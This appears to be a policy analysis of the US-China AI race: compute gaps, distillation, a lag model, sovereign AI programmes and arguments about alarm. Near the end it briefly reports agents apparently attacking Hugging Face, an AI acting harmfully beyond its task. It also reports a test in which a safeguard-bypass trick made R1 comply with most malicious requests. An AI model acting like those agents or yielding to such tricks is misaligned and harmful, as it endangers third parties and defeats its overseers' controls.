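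The US government has promised to help fight distillation, and a House committee unanimously approved a bill against it. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted that the government's plans would worry Chinese laboratories much. Many are already barred from the American services they copy, so another ban will matter only if it makes access harder or punishment more likely.

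### Whether a follower can overtake

Like Moonshot, DeepSeek admits that it is still behind. It wrote that V4 Pro's reasoning trailed the frontier by about three to six months.

To overtake through efficiency alone, a developer with a sixteenth of the leader's compute would need to be more than 16 times as efficient as the leader. Suppose it improved 2.5 times a year, as Moonshot says it did, while the leader made no progress at all. After three years its advantage would be:

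2.5³ ≈ 15.6

The follower would still be slightly behind. In reality, the leader would also improve, partly by reading the follower's papers. The follower could overtake the leader only by making an exceptional discovery and keeping it secret.

Imitation alone is also unlikely to put a follower ahead. On the same competition problems, R1 solved about 80% and the Qwen model distilled from it solved 73%. A student model can combine the strengths of several teachers, but it has no examples of abilities that none of them has.

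However, a developer can start with imitation and then improve the student through reinforcement learning. In mathematics and programming, an automatic check can reward an answer that the teacher would never have found. This may be how GLM-5.2 beat Claude Mythos Preview on one of CAISI's mathematics tests. Going further this way takes a lot of compute. DeepSeek's R1 report concluded that distillation is economical, but that progress beyond current limits may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

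Lambert suggests that the order could also change if models begin to improve themselves using data from their users, because companies that release models sooner would collect that data sooner. Moonshot says that an early version of Kimi K3 already did most of the work of optimising the low-level code that runs on its chips. American companies have more users and more compute for this, so a Chinese developer would probably benefit most if its rivals held back their best models for a long time.

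## Whether a third country could build a leading model

Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, scored 26 on the Artificial Analysis index in early November 2026. Later that month, the leading Chinese model scored 47 and the leading American model scored 65. A well-funded third country could plausibly catch up with the Chinese developers, because it can buy chips that they can't. Catching up with the American developers would take far more computing power than the European or Korean programmes give any single developer.

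### What governments want from their own AI

A sovereign AI programme is a government-backed effort to have AI models or computing capacity under national control. Stanford HAI describes sovereignty as a central principle of the AI policies that governments adopted in 2025. South Korea wants a national model close to the frontier. India also supports models for local languages and public services. The European Union is mainly paying for computing capacity within its borders.

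One reason for a third country to build its own model is fear of losing access to foreign ones. The EU relies on other countries for more than 80% of its key digital products, services and infrastructure, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026), an EU website. The withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June showed that foreign customers can lose access to American models. Mistral's chief scientist, Guillaume Lample, said some of his customers can't get enough access to closed models to defend themselves against hackers, according to Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique*. A weaker model solves the access problem if the customer can keep a copy, so a programme can be worth its cost even if it doesn't produce a leading model.

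### Mistral's small cluster

t3n's *Souveränes ChatGPT?* (2026) says people regard Mistral, a private company, as the only EU laboratory that can compete globally. Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia chips and its predecessor, Large 3, on 3,000 Nvidia H200s. Large 4 has about a trillion parameters and activates roughly 50 billion at a time.

It is unclear which Nvidia chips Mistral used for Large 4. If they were as fast as the GB300, Cunningham's estimate that 50,000 GB300s could complete a run the size of Kimi K3's in five days gives:

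5 days × 50,000 ÷ 3,800 ≈ 66 days

In this best case, Mistral had enough chips for a final run as large as Moonshot's, so the size of that run wouldn't explain why Mistral's model is 21 points behind the best Chinese model. Mistral may have had too little computing power left for experiments and post-training. Raschka (2026), who tracks the designs of language models, breaks the score down into 41 for knowledge work, 32 for general ability, 19 for coding and 13 for science. Post-training with reinforcement learning has helped a lot in coding, so the low coding score fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

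Mistral's own early results show a similar pattern. Large 4 trailed Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on a software engineering test but scored three times as high as GPT-6 Astra on a test of legal work.

Epoch AI's *Mistral Medium 3* gives this older model, released in May 2025, an ECI score of 133. OpenAI had passed that score with o1-mini in September 2024, so Mistral was 7.8 months behind. China's lag on the same day, measured the same way, was 4.6 months. Mistral was therefore already behind the Chinese developers, but only by about three months.

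Mistral raised €3 billion (about $3.5 billion) in September 2026 in a round led by the South Korean company Samsung Electronics, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. Moonshot raised about the same amount in July. Mistral's new funding came too late to do much for Large 4, which the company previewed on 6 October. heise online's *Mistral AI* reported that Mistral is also borrowing $830 million for a data centre near Paris.

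### The European gigafactories

The EU plans up to seven large computing centres, which it calls AI gigafactories. Eighteen member states have agreed to buy computing time from them jointly, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*. The EU and national governments will provide up to €10 billion and expect private investors to add at least €20 billion.

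The whole €30 billion comes to $34.5 billion at about $1.15 per euro. Google alone plans to spend about $200 billion on data centres and other equipment in 2026, or $34.5 billion roughly every nine weeks. The European money will be spread over several years. Most of the public share will come from the next long-term EU budget, which starts in 2028, according to *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) by EuroHPC JU, the EU body that runs the programme.

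The centres are due to open by the second half of 2028, within 18 months of their selection in early 2027. That date may slip. In November, EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) moved the deadline for one of the two groups of bids to February 2027 because some governments had not finished approving their budgets.

When the European Commission proposed the gigafactories in 2025, it spoke of about 100,000 advanced chips at each. If all seven had that many GB300s, together they would have:

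7 × 100,000 × 2.5 = 1.75 million H100-equivalents

This is almost exactly what OpenAI alone used at the end of 2025. Newer chips would raise the European total, but OpenAI's capacity more than quadrupled in 2025, so the company will probably be far ahead by 2028. The estimate is also too high because some sites will be smaller. w.media's *EU planning seven AI gigafactories with €30 billion investment* (2026) reported that three projects will start with at most twice as many chips as the most powerful existing European centre.

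Researchers, public authorities and small companies will share this capacity, so the gigafactories could help many European businesses use AI without producing a leading model.

### South Korea's national competition

South Korea has the most direct plan to build a national frontier model. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five groups of companies to build models from scratch, according to The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (2025). The ministry provides chips and eliminates teams in successive rounds. The goal is to reach 95% of the performance of the world's leading models.

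The second round ended in August 2026 with four teams competing for three places. Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) reports that the best Korean model, from Motif Technologies, scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, while the leading American models scored between 61 and 63. The Korean model's score was about 75% of the top score. To meet the target, a Korean model needed 58 to 60, depending on which American model counts as the standard.

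Even so, Korean developers had improved quickly. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 vs K-EXAONE* lists a score of only 22 for K-EXAONE, an earlier model from LG, on what seems to be the same or a very similar version of the index. Motif's 47 can't be compared directly with Mistral's 26, because Artificial Analysis had made its index much harder by November.

The ministry eliminated Motif. Benchmarks counted for 40 points, expert judgement for 35 and user ratings for 25, and Motif appears to have done badly on user ratings. The competition therefore rewards useful products as well as capability, which makes sense for a public programme but can eliminate the team closest to the frontier.

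The three remaining teams, LG, SK Telecom and Upstage, will get 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government* (2026). If each team gets 1,000, the government would supply about 6,800 H100-equivalents in total, or 0.4% of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. The ministry is considering giving all its chips to one company. That would triple the winner's share, but unless the company had a large supply of its own, the government would still have to buy many more chips to make it competitive.

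### The Gulf states, India and Japan

The United Arab Emirates develops the Falcon models, which focus on Arabic, regional uses and small devices, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next*. Saudi Arabia set up a state-owned AI company, Humain, in 2025. Both countries have plenty of capital, but they need American licences to import advanced chips.

India has much less money for the task. In March 2024 its cabinet approved 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.25 billion) for the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme that pays for shared computing power, data, startups and Indian models. At the rate Google plans to spend in 2026, that budget would last a little over two days.

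Japanese developers mostly build models for particular industries or for Japanese speakers. Preferred Networks adapts its PLaMo models for finance, health care and manufacturing, and Rakuten's model is mainly for Japanese users. Sakana AI, founded by former Google researchers, says its Fugu Ultra system can match Anthropic's Mythos, but the system combines models from American laboratories, so it depends on the companies that Japan would have to overtake.

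The table gives a rough judgement of what each country would need most to build a leading model of its own.

| Country | Most important missing input | Would more state money supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| France and the rest of the EU | Enough chips for one developer | Yes, if governments concentrated it |
| South Korea | Enough chips for one developer | Yes, but it would take far more than the current programme |
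| UAE and Saudi Arabia | A leading research team | Partly, through high salaries |
| India | Money and chips | Yes, but the budget would have to grow many times over |
| Japan | Computing power for large training runs | Probably, if the government backed a single developer |
| United Kingdom | A large developer under British ownership | Not easily |

The Gulf states are the clearest example of why money alone is not enough. They could afford the chips for a frontier model but have not produced one, because they also need experienced researchers and permission to import the chips. More public money would help most in Europe and South Korea, which already have teams that can train large models.

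### How a third country might reach the frontier

A pooled European effort has the best chance of catching up with China. If the EU spent the gigafactory budget on a single developer, that developer would have $34.5 billion, compared with the $23 billion that DeepSeek raised in its two rounds. It could also buy Nvidia's best chips legally. But 18 governments would have to agree to put public money into one company, probably based in another country. The plan for up to seven sites suggests that they would rather divide the investment among several countries.

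A Gulf state could also try to build a leading model with American chips. Abu Dhabi could pay for a very large cluster and perhaps build it faster than a European government would, but its progress would depend on American approval. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised exports of chips equivalent to up to 35,000 GB300s each to Humain and the Emirati company G42. That is about 87,500 H100-equivalents per company, or 5% of what OpenAI used at the end of that year. Later licences may have added more, but Washington could stop issuing them if a Gulf laboratory threatened the American lead.

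A government could also try to recruit a leading team. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and by July 2025 its Grok 4 was about level with OpenAI's o3 on the ECI. A new company with enough money can therefore reach the frontier within about two years.

Building a leading model also takes a great deal of computing power. Epoch AI estimates, with low confidence, that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4. Even if Mistral's 3,800 chips were GB300s, a training run of that size would take them nearly four years. So a government trying to hire away a famous team would have to promise it a huge cluster as well as high pay, and the researchers would have to believe that promise before they moved.

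Of these possibilities, a European or Korean developer catching up with the best Chinese models seems the most realistic. It could happen sooner if the November rule on rented chips slows Moonshot and its rivals. A newcomer could probably overtake the American companies only if those companies stopped improving for a long time, since they already have the teams, chips and revenue that it would have to build up.

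### How to count Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, complicates any count by country. It began as a British company and still has its headquarters in London, though Google bought it in 2014. Epoch AI says that the United States has developed every frontier model since 2023, but its data list Google DeepMind under both the United States and the United Kingdom. The table for its study of how fast AI is improving lists the United Kingdom first for Gemini 3 Pro.

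Counting Google DeepMind as British would change which country was in the lead at times. According to Epoch AI, Gemini 2.5 Pro set a new ECI record on 31 March 2025, which lasted until OpenAI released o3 on 16 April. In Epoch's data for the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score, 154, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had 152, so on that count the United Kingdom would have been ahead of both the United States and China.

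Our World in Data's *Highest MMLU score achieved by an AI model, by country of origin* (2026) groups models by where the developer is based and combines France, Germany and the United Kingdom into "Europe". This rule doesn't settle whether a subsidiary's models count toward the country where it is headquartered or the one where its owner is.

When judging which country builds the most capable model, it is usually better to credit a model to its owner's country. Google pays for Gemini and supplies the chips, and the American government could restrict Gemini as it restricted Anthropic's models. London's role shows that Britain has researchers who can work at the frontier. But buying the laboratory wouldn't be enough to give Britain a national champion, because the laboratory would lose Google, its main source of chips and money.

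Ownership can also make it hard to assign a developer to one country. Samsung led Mistral's largest funding round, and the Canadian developer Cohere has made a deal with Germany's Aleph Alpha. A ranking by country should therefore state in advance how it assigns models to countries. For example, it could use the country where the developer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters on the day the model is released.

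## Which input limits China most

A shortage of advanced computing power limits Chinese developers most. For the richest of them, policy now restricts access to it more than lack of money does. China has researchers who can build strong models, and its largest companies have begun to spend heavily, but they can't freely buy or rent the chips that large training runs need. In a simple model of the lag, a tenfold shortage of computing power sets a follower back about 10 months, while a three-month delay in learning the leader's methods sets it back about one month.

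### A simple model of the lag

Suppose one developer leads, another follows, and a model's capability depends only on its effective compute.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the first example |
|---|---|---|
| L | Lag, in years | To be calculated |
| r | Leader's training compute divided by the follower's on the same date | 10 |
| c | Yearly growth factor of training compute | 5 |
| a | Yearly growth factor of algorithmic efficiency | 3 |
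| d | Years before the leader's methods reach the follower | 0.25 |
| b | Follower's gain in efficiency from distillation and other borrowing | 1, meaning no gain |

If the leader starts with effective compute K, after t years it has:

K × cᵗ × aᵗ

The follower has 1/r of the training compute, uses methods that are d years old, and multiplies its efficiency by b through borrowing:

(K × cᵗ ÷ r) × a^(t − d) × b

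The lag is how long ago the leader had the effective compute that the follower has now:

(K × cᵗ ÷ r) × a^(t − d) × b = K × c^(t − L) × a^(t − L)

Dividing both sides by K × cᵗ × aᵗ and rearranging gives:

(c × a)^L = r × a^d ÷ b

Taking natural logarithms then gives the lag:

L = (ln r + d ln a − ln b) / ln(c a)

The growth rate of compute comes from Epoch AI, which estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a range of four to six. The value of a is close to Ho and colleagues' central estimate of algorithmic progress. Three months is a reasonable minimum for d because even a follower that understood a new method immediately would still have to train a model with it, as Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out.

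With these values the lag is about 11.4 months. If borrowing triples the follower's efficiency (b = 3), the lag falls to 6.6 months. If the leader's compute advantage then doubles to 20, the lag rises to 9.6 months. These are illustrations, not estimates of China's actual lag.

Because of the logarithms, each cause adds or subtracts a separate number of months. In the second example, the compute gap adds about 10 months, the delay in learning methods adds a little over one, and borrowing subtracts almost five. Each doubling of r adds 3.1 months. A follower that doubled its efficiency with a method it developed itself and kept secret would catch up by the same 3.1 months.

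Faster copying would therefore do little for China. Increasing d from three months to seven would lengthen the lag by only 1.6 months. Seven months is about how long a small academic team, working from limited public information, took to come close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures.

### Using estimates for real models

Epoch AI has estimated the training compute of several models from 2025. The ratio r depends heavily on which ones an analyst compares:

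| Models compared | r | Lag with b = 1 | Lag with b = 3 | b needed for a seven-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max | 4.4 | 7.8 months | 2.9 months | 1.2 |
| GPT-5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking | 15.7 | 13.4 months | 8.6 months | 4.3 |
| Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max | 33.3 | 16.8 months | 11.9 months | 9.0 |

Epoch AI labels its figures for GPT-5, Qwen3-Max and Grok 4 as speculative. The last column shows how much borrowing would reconcile each ratio with the seven-month average lag that Epoch AI measured. Several combinations work, so matching the measured lag doesn't prove that any one set of values is right.

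The middle row is the most plausible. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation makes a follower several times as efficient, which could mean 4.3 times but is unlikely to mean nine. Original work may also account for some of the 4.3. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* calls distillation only a partial explanation and says American AI leaders have recognised genuine innovations in Chinese technical reports.

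The result is less sensitive to algorithmic progress. With r = 10 and b = 3, the lag is 7.4 months if efficiency grows by a factor of 1.8 a year and 5.9 months if it grows by a factor of 5.3, the two ends of the range from Ho and colleagues. Faster progress shortens the lag because the leader passed the follower's present level more recently, but only while the lag is longer than d. In the first row of the table, where the lag with borrowing is about three months, changing a makes almost no difference.

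The model can also be used to check Anthropic's forecast that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic cites a study estimating that the United States would have roughly 11 times as much available compute as China if Washington tightened its controls. With r = 11 and no borrowing, the lag is 11.8 months, just below Anthropic's range. A 24-month lag would require r to be about 171, so something else would have to change to produce it, such as American developers improving their methods faster than Chinese developers can copy them.

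### What the model leaves out

The formula assumes that both sides' compute grows at the same rate. If the leader's compute grew fivefold a year and the follower's fourfold, each year r would rise by a quarter and the lag would grow by about one month. Epoch AI guessed in April 2026 that the overall compute gap had not changed much, but expected American data-centre construction and export controls to widen it in the near term.

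It also treats capability as one quantity. Epoch AI found that DeepSeek's distillation of R1 into Qwen models appeared to reduce the pretraining compute needed several-fold on a science benchmark and more than a hundredfold on a mathematics one. So b depends on the task, which is consistent with Chinese models' uneven results in CAISI's tests.

Treating a as the same for both sides is also a simplification. Some inventions save more compute in larger training runs, so the developer with more chips benefits more from them even if everyone reads the same papers. One example is the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models.

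Finally, the model doesn't distinguish pretraining from post-training, so it can't predict when a restriction will start to affect Chinese laboratories. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Chan said that measures against distillation are likely to affect some Chinese laboratories sooner, because they disrupt the post-training behind intermediate releases. Limits on rented computing would mainly affect the pretraining of the next flagships.

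### Llama 4, Grok 4 and DeepSeek R1

Money and chips don't decide everything, since Meta had plenty of both and still fell behind in 2025. In July 2024, its Llama 3.1 405B was about two months behind the frontier on Epoch AI's index. Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, scored 132.7, a level OpenAI had passed almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek's R1, released 11 weeks before Maverick, scored 139.3.

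Meta had also previewed a much larger model, Llama 4 Behemoth, but delayed it because engineers struggled to improve it substantially, according to *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (Nusca, 2025). A year later Meta still hadn't released it. Understanding AI adds that Meta had tuned versions of Llama 4 for prominent benchmarks and then released different versions.

Llama 4 shows that a rich company can waste its advantages, but it is weaker evidence that chips don't matter. SemiAnalysis' *Meta Superintelligence* describes Meta's later rebuilding as a move from being "GPU-poor" to having a great many chips per researcher. So the Llama team may have had less computing power than Meta's wealth suggests.

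Money helped Meta recover. It invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and spent billions more on staff and equipment for a new laboratory. In April 2026 that laboratory released Muse Spark, which was competitive with the leading models on many of Meta's own tests (Fortune, 2026).

Unlike Meta, xAI started from nothing and nearly caught up with the leading developers by spending heavily. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. But xAI used its chips inefficiently. Grok 3, released in February 2025, took about 88 times as much training compute as DeepSeek's R1 and scored slightly lower. Part of the reason is that DeepSeek had trained R1 to reason at length, which Epoch AI considers a much larger efficiency gain than most innovations bring.

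xAI then adopted the same approach on a large scale. It said it had used 10 times as much compute for reinforcement learning on Grok 4 as on Grok 3, according to Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*. Total training compute rose only about 1.4 times, but the score rose from 138.7 to 147.4. OpenAI had pioneered the idea, and xAI had enough chips to exploit it quickly.

Even so, Grok 4 didn't take the lead on Epoch's index. OpenAI's o3-pro had already scored higher, and GPT-5 also beat it four weeks later with perhaps an eighth of the training compute. By July 2026 Anthropic and Google, which had better models than xAI, were paying it $26 billion a year for computing capacity, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Future of Meta Superintelligence*.

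DeepSeek built R1 with its founder's money and about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP of compute. That is perhaps a tenth of what OpenAI used for o1, although Epoch AI calls its o1 figure a speculative guess. R1 scored within three points of o1. Good researchers made up for having much less money and far fewer chips, but they were using an approach that OpenAI had already shown to work.

DeepSeek has since become a much more expensive company to run. In April 2026, The Decoder reported that it was discussing a funding round of at least $300 million. By June it had raised about $7.5 billion. R1 is therefore poor evidence that a developer could stay near the frontier in 2027 on a small budget.

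These cases differ in many ways besides their inputs, so they can't show exactly how much each input matters. They suggest that chips are necessary but not sufficient. Meta and xAI could buy what they lacked, and both got close to the leaders. A Chinese developer with the same money could hire researchers, but it would need official permission to get the chips.

### Money and permission to buy chips

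Grok 4's training cost of $490 million is a rough guide to the price of one very large training run. Moonshot's July funding round of $3.5 billion would cover that seven times, though Moonshot must also pay for experiments, staff and customers' use of its models, and $490 million wouldn't buy the whole cluster. But finishing Grok 4's training in 90 days would take about 114,000 H100s working together, and Moonshot can't legally buy or rent that much advanced American computing power abroad unless someone obtains a licence.

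Tencent is an even clearer test because it has plenty of other income. Its capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 was 81.4 billion yuan (about $12 billion), according to The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won’t hurt cloud revenue*. That was more than it spent in all of 2025. Yet its president, Martin Lau, told analysts that the new American rule would probably slow its next model. He said the supply of advanced computing power available to Chinese companies had shrunk, whether they rented it abroad or built their own, according to *腾讯：资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值* (2026) by the Chinese business outlet Yicai (第一财经).

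Tencent says its efficient models can serve users on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips, so it doesn't expect the chip shortage to hurt its cloud revenue much. The shortage mainly hurts training, where the cause is policy rather than a lack of money.

Some of that policy is Chinese, since Beijing has in effect blocked imports of Nvidia's H200 chips. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* says a large number are reportedly stockpiled in Hong Kong and could enter the mainland if Chinese officials reversed course.

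Even removing every restriction wouldn't close the gap, because American companies outspend Chinese ones by roughly 10 to one and would still buy far more chips. Chinese companies would probably spend more if better chips were available, as Tencent's sudden increase suggests. In the model, cutting r from 10 to five would shorten a 6.6-month lag to 3.5 months. Money would then become a more serious limit, especially for the startups.

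### How a chip shortage spreads

A shortage of chips also limits which ideas researchers can test. MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, according to Epoch AI. The two companies could skip most of those experiments if copying from the leaders were enough.

A shortage of computing power probably changes what Chinese researchers invent more than it increases how much they invent. It pushes them towards efficiency, as DeepSeek's work suggests, while a leader may avoid untested methods because a failed run is so expensive. But Google and OpenAI had plenty of computing power when they developed modern Transformer-based language models, the laws that predict how performance improves with scale, and reasoning models.

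A chip shortage can also hurt funding. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are believed to have large stocks of Nvidia chips and can fund their AI work from their other businesses, but DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai must keep releasing models to raise money. Ivan Su of the financial-services firm Morningstar told the Hindustan Times that for these startups "stalling out is an existential risk". A startup that can't get chips may release its next model late, raise less money, and then be unable to pay for chips when they become available. A Shanghai-based investor warned that top engineers might also leave for other jobs or other countries if they have no chips to work with.

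Restrictions on chips and on distillation can have a large combined effect even if each is modest. Suppose the loss of rented chips cut China's computing power by a quarter, raising r from 10 to 13.3, while American safeguards cut b from three to two. The lag would rise from 6.6 months to 9.6, the same as if the American compute advantage had doubled. In The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, Shanghai venture capitalist Bob Chen described the combination as a "total lockdown" in the short term. That description is too strong if Washington grants licences or Chinese developers find less protected models to copy.

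### Whether AI-run research would make the lead grow

AI systems already help researchers write code and run experiments. If they did much of the work of improving AI, the leader could use its best models to build better ones, which would then do better research. This feedback loop, known as recursive self-improvement, could turn a steady lead into a growing one.

The effect of AI-run research on the lead depends on how much the follower can copy. Suppose it doubled the growth in algorithmic efficiency from three times a year to six, with r = 10 and b = 3. If the new methods still reached the follower after three months, the lag would fall from 6.6 months to 5.8. But the leader's advantage at any given time would rise from 4.4 times the follower's effective compute to 5.2 times, because each month of lag would represent more progress.

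If the leader instead kept the extra improvements to itself, its efficiency would grow sixfold a year and the follower's threefold, so the leader's advantage in effective compute would double every year. The follower's lag would then grow by about 2.4 months a year, even if the gap in physical compute stayed the same.

Epoch AI thinks this kind of widening is possible because companies with more chips can run more copies of the best AI systems on their own research. Anthropic also expects an advantage in chips to lead to an advantage in algorithms. Rivals can't distil the leader's newest model or use it in their own research until the leader releases it.

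The evidence that this has already happened is weak. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged the gains from AI-run research to be "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", though models have improved considerably since then. Progress on its index sped up by about 90% in April 2024, but China did not fall steadily further behind. Epoch AI links that acceleration to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, which Chinese developers copied within months.

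That history may be a poor guide to AI-run research. OpenAI had to release o1 to sell it, and the release showed competitors what was possible. OpenAI wouldn't have to release an internal research system or explain the methods the system found.

But Chinese developers can use AI for research too. Moonshot says it has already done so with an early version of Kimi K3, and Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of using American models to speed up their own research. In Anthropic's less favourable scenario for 2028, continued access to those models helps China approach parity. Using AI for research could therefore narrow the gap if American companies sell access to their best systems and can't keep Chinese developers out.

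Statements from Chinese executives are also inconclusive. Tang Jie, who heads Z.ai, said in early 2026 that the gap might be widening. In June, when Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable in early 2027, Tang replied that it "won’t take that long".

AI-run research seems more likely to widen the American lead than to narrow it, because the developers with the most chips and the best unreleased models benefit most from it. The clearest evidence would be China's lag continuing to grow while the compute gap and China's access to American methods stayed the same. That will be hard to observe in 2027, because the new rule on rented chips and the safeguards against distillation are changing both at once.

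## The arguments for and against alarm

*The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (2023), a Foreign Affairs essay by Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding, argued that Americans were too afraid of Chinese AI. It underestimated how quickly Chinese developers would catch up, but it was right about the chip shortage and about how much those developers relied on American work. The better reasons for alarm today concern what Chinese models can do while a few months behind American ones. There is much less evidence that China is about to take the lead.

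### The debate in 2023

The essay responded to warnings from technology executives. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Senate that regulation could slow American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, said the United States was in a "relatively precarious position". New rules might have restricted both men's companies.

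Toner, Xiao and Ding replied that China was in no position to benefit. Chinese researchers had told them that Chinese language models were at least two or three years behind. They had found 17 Chinese models that used Nvidia chips and only three that used Chinese ones. Chinese developers also faced censorship and strict AI rules. They concluded that the United States could regulate its own companies without handing China the lead. China's science minister, Wang Zhigang, had also been cautious that March, saying that "China must wait" for results comparable to ChatGPT's, according to The Nation's *China’s Race to Become an AI Superpower*.

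| Claim in 2023 | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| China trails by "years, not months" | Contradicted: Epoch AI's lag has averaged seven months and peaked at 14 |
| Chinese developers depend on foreign research | Partly supported: they still follow American breakthroughs, but also produce original methods |
| A shortage of advanced chips holds China back | Supported |
| Censorship and strict rules could seriously impede Chinese developers | Little sign of it so far |
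| American regulation would not let China surge ahead | Untested, because Washington turned towards deregulation |

One Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that censorship rules didn't allow his country's models to count to 10, because eight and nine could refer to the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. The rules haven't stopped Chinese companies from building strong models, perhaps because mathematics and programming rarely touch on politics.

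*Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, a later forum post, collected stronger predictions from other sceptics, such as that there was "no appreciable risk" from non-Western countries. One commenter replied that everyone had expected China to follow quickly and that the sceptics had only doubted it would lead. But "years, not months" was a claim about how quickly China could follow, so that defence doesn't apply to it.

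### Whether a lead of months is long enough

Anthropic, which competes with Chinese laboratories, wants democracies to have a lead of 12 to 24 months. It argues that a lead of several months would leave them too little time to set rules, because a government can put a new AI capability into use within weeks, and companies with a rival close behind will feel pressure to skip safety measures.

Anthropic's own example shows that even a shorter lead is useful, because defenders can do a lot in a few months if they get the model first. With early access to Claude Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025.

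Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, also calls the gap "narrow and fragile", The Korea Times reported. But she doesn't conclude that the United States must race. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, she asks whose agendas the rivalry serves.

The Cipher Brief's *The AI race won’t be won by the best model* replies that a lead of months gives an army almost no advantage, because armed forces take years to adopt new technology. If so, falling months behind would do an army little harm. This argument is weaker for hacking, where an attacker can use a new model almost immediately.

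### Repression, hacking and the military

Authoritarian governments have always needed people to watch and punish others. Anthropic argues that powerful AI could do much of this work and would also strengthen China's hackers and armed forces. It concludes that democracies should build the most capable systems first. It says the Chinese military already uses DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

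However, much of this doesn't require the best model. The authorities in Xinjiang relied on facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications, and DeepSeek's models trail the American ones. A longer American lead would therefore prevent less repression than Anthropic suggests. The company's argument is stronger for hacking, because the first government with a model that finds unknown software flaws can exploit those flaws before anyone fixes them.

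Chinese officials have the same fear about American models. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Claude and GPT as tools that make it easier to find and "weaponize" such flaws, according to The Korea Times. Anthropic quotes a Chinese security analyst who said after Mythos Preview that China was still sharpening swords while the other side had a Gatling gun. China now has more reason for this fear, since American models are better at hacking.

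### Cheap models and the world's users

Chinese open-weight models could win most of the world's AI users without being the most capable, because they are cheap and easy to obtain. R Street Institute's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* warns that many countries will therefore choose them despite the security risks. The institute, a free-market think tank, wants the US government to promote American alternatives.

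The price difference is large. *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that DeepSeek listed V4 Pro at $3.96 per million output tokens around September, compared with $20 for Claude Opus 5.5. That fivefold gap is much smaller than the 35-fold gap with GPT-5.5 earlier in the year. Edelman said in the Brookings podcast that some American companies privately admit to using Chinese models because they cost 5% as much, even though it makes them uncomfortable.

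But widespread use of a Chinese model doesn't necessarily pay for the next one. Microsoft, for example, offers DeepSeek's R1 to its own cloud customers. Governments can also block Chinese products. In October the US Department of Energy announced that federal civilian agencies had to remove DeepSeek from their systems. Anthropic says businesses have been slower to adopt Chinese open-weight models than closed frontier ones, and that Chinese laboratories now seem to be keeping their best models closed.

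Anthropic describes a future in which Huawei and Alibaba data centres run cheap, "good enough" models across poorer countries. In that scenario, China can export its own chips because it uses American ones at home. That looks unlikely soon, since Huawei can't meet Chinese demand and the November rule restricts rented American computing power. Cheap models are a better reason to worry about China's influence abroad than about who builds the next leading model.

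### Capable models with weaker safeguards

Once a laboratory publishes a model's weights, users can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the model. Chinese laboratories publish the weights of more of their strongest models than American laboratories do, and the safeguards on Chinese models have often been weaker. In a CAISI test cited by Anthropic, a version of R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations by 2025. Dangerous capabilities that American companies restrict could therefore reach criminals within months.

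The danger from open-weight models is one of the strongest arguments for alarm, because it exists even if China never takes the lead. If Chinese models lagged further behind, defenders would have more time, but the danger would remain. American companies contribute to it too by publishing open-weight models, and the Chinese company Z.ai showed some caution when it delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3.

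Some also worry that haste will cause an accident. Foreign Affairs' *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023), published just before the essay by Toner, Xiao and Ding, compared the danger to Chernobyl and said Beijing's haste had invited disaster before. So far, the best-documented accidents with frontier models have been American, including an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026.

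### Robots, factories and the spread of AI

Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) argues that power comes from using AI throughout the economy. China has put AI into factories, ports, power grids and hospitals, so it may already be years ahead in this respect. Edelman similarly said of China in the Brookings podcast, "While we are looking for benchmarks, they are wiring the factory floor."

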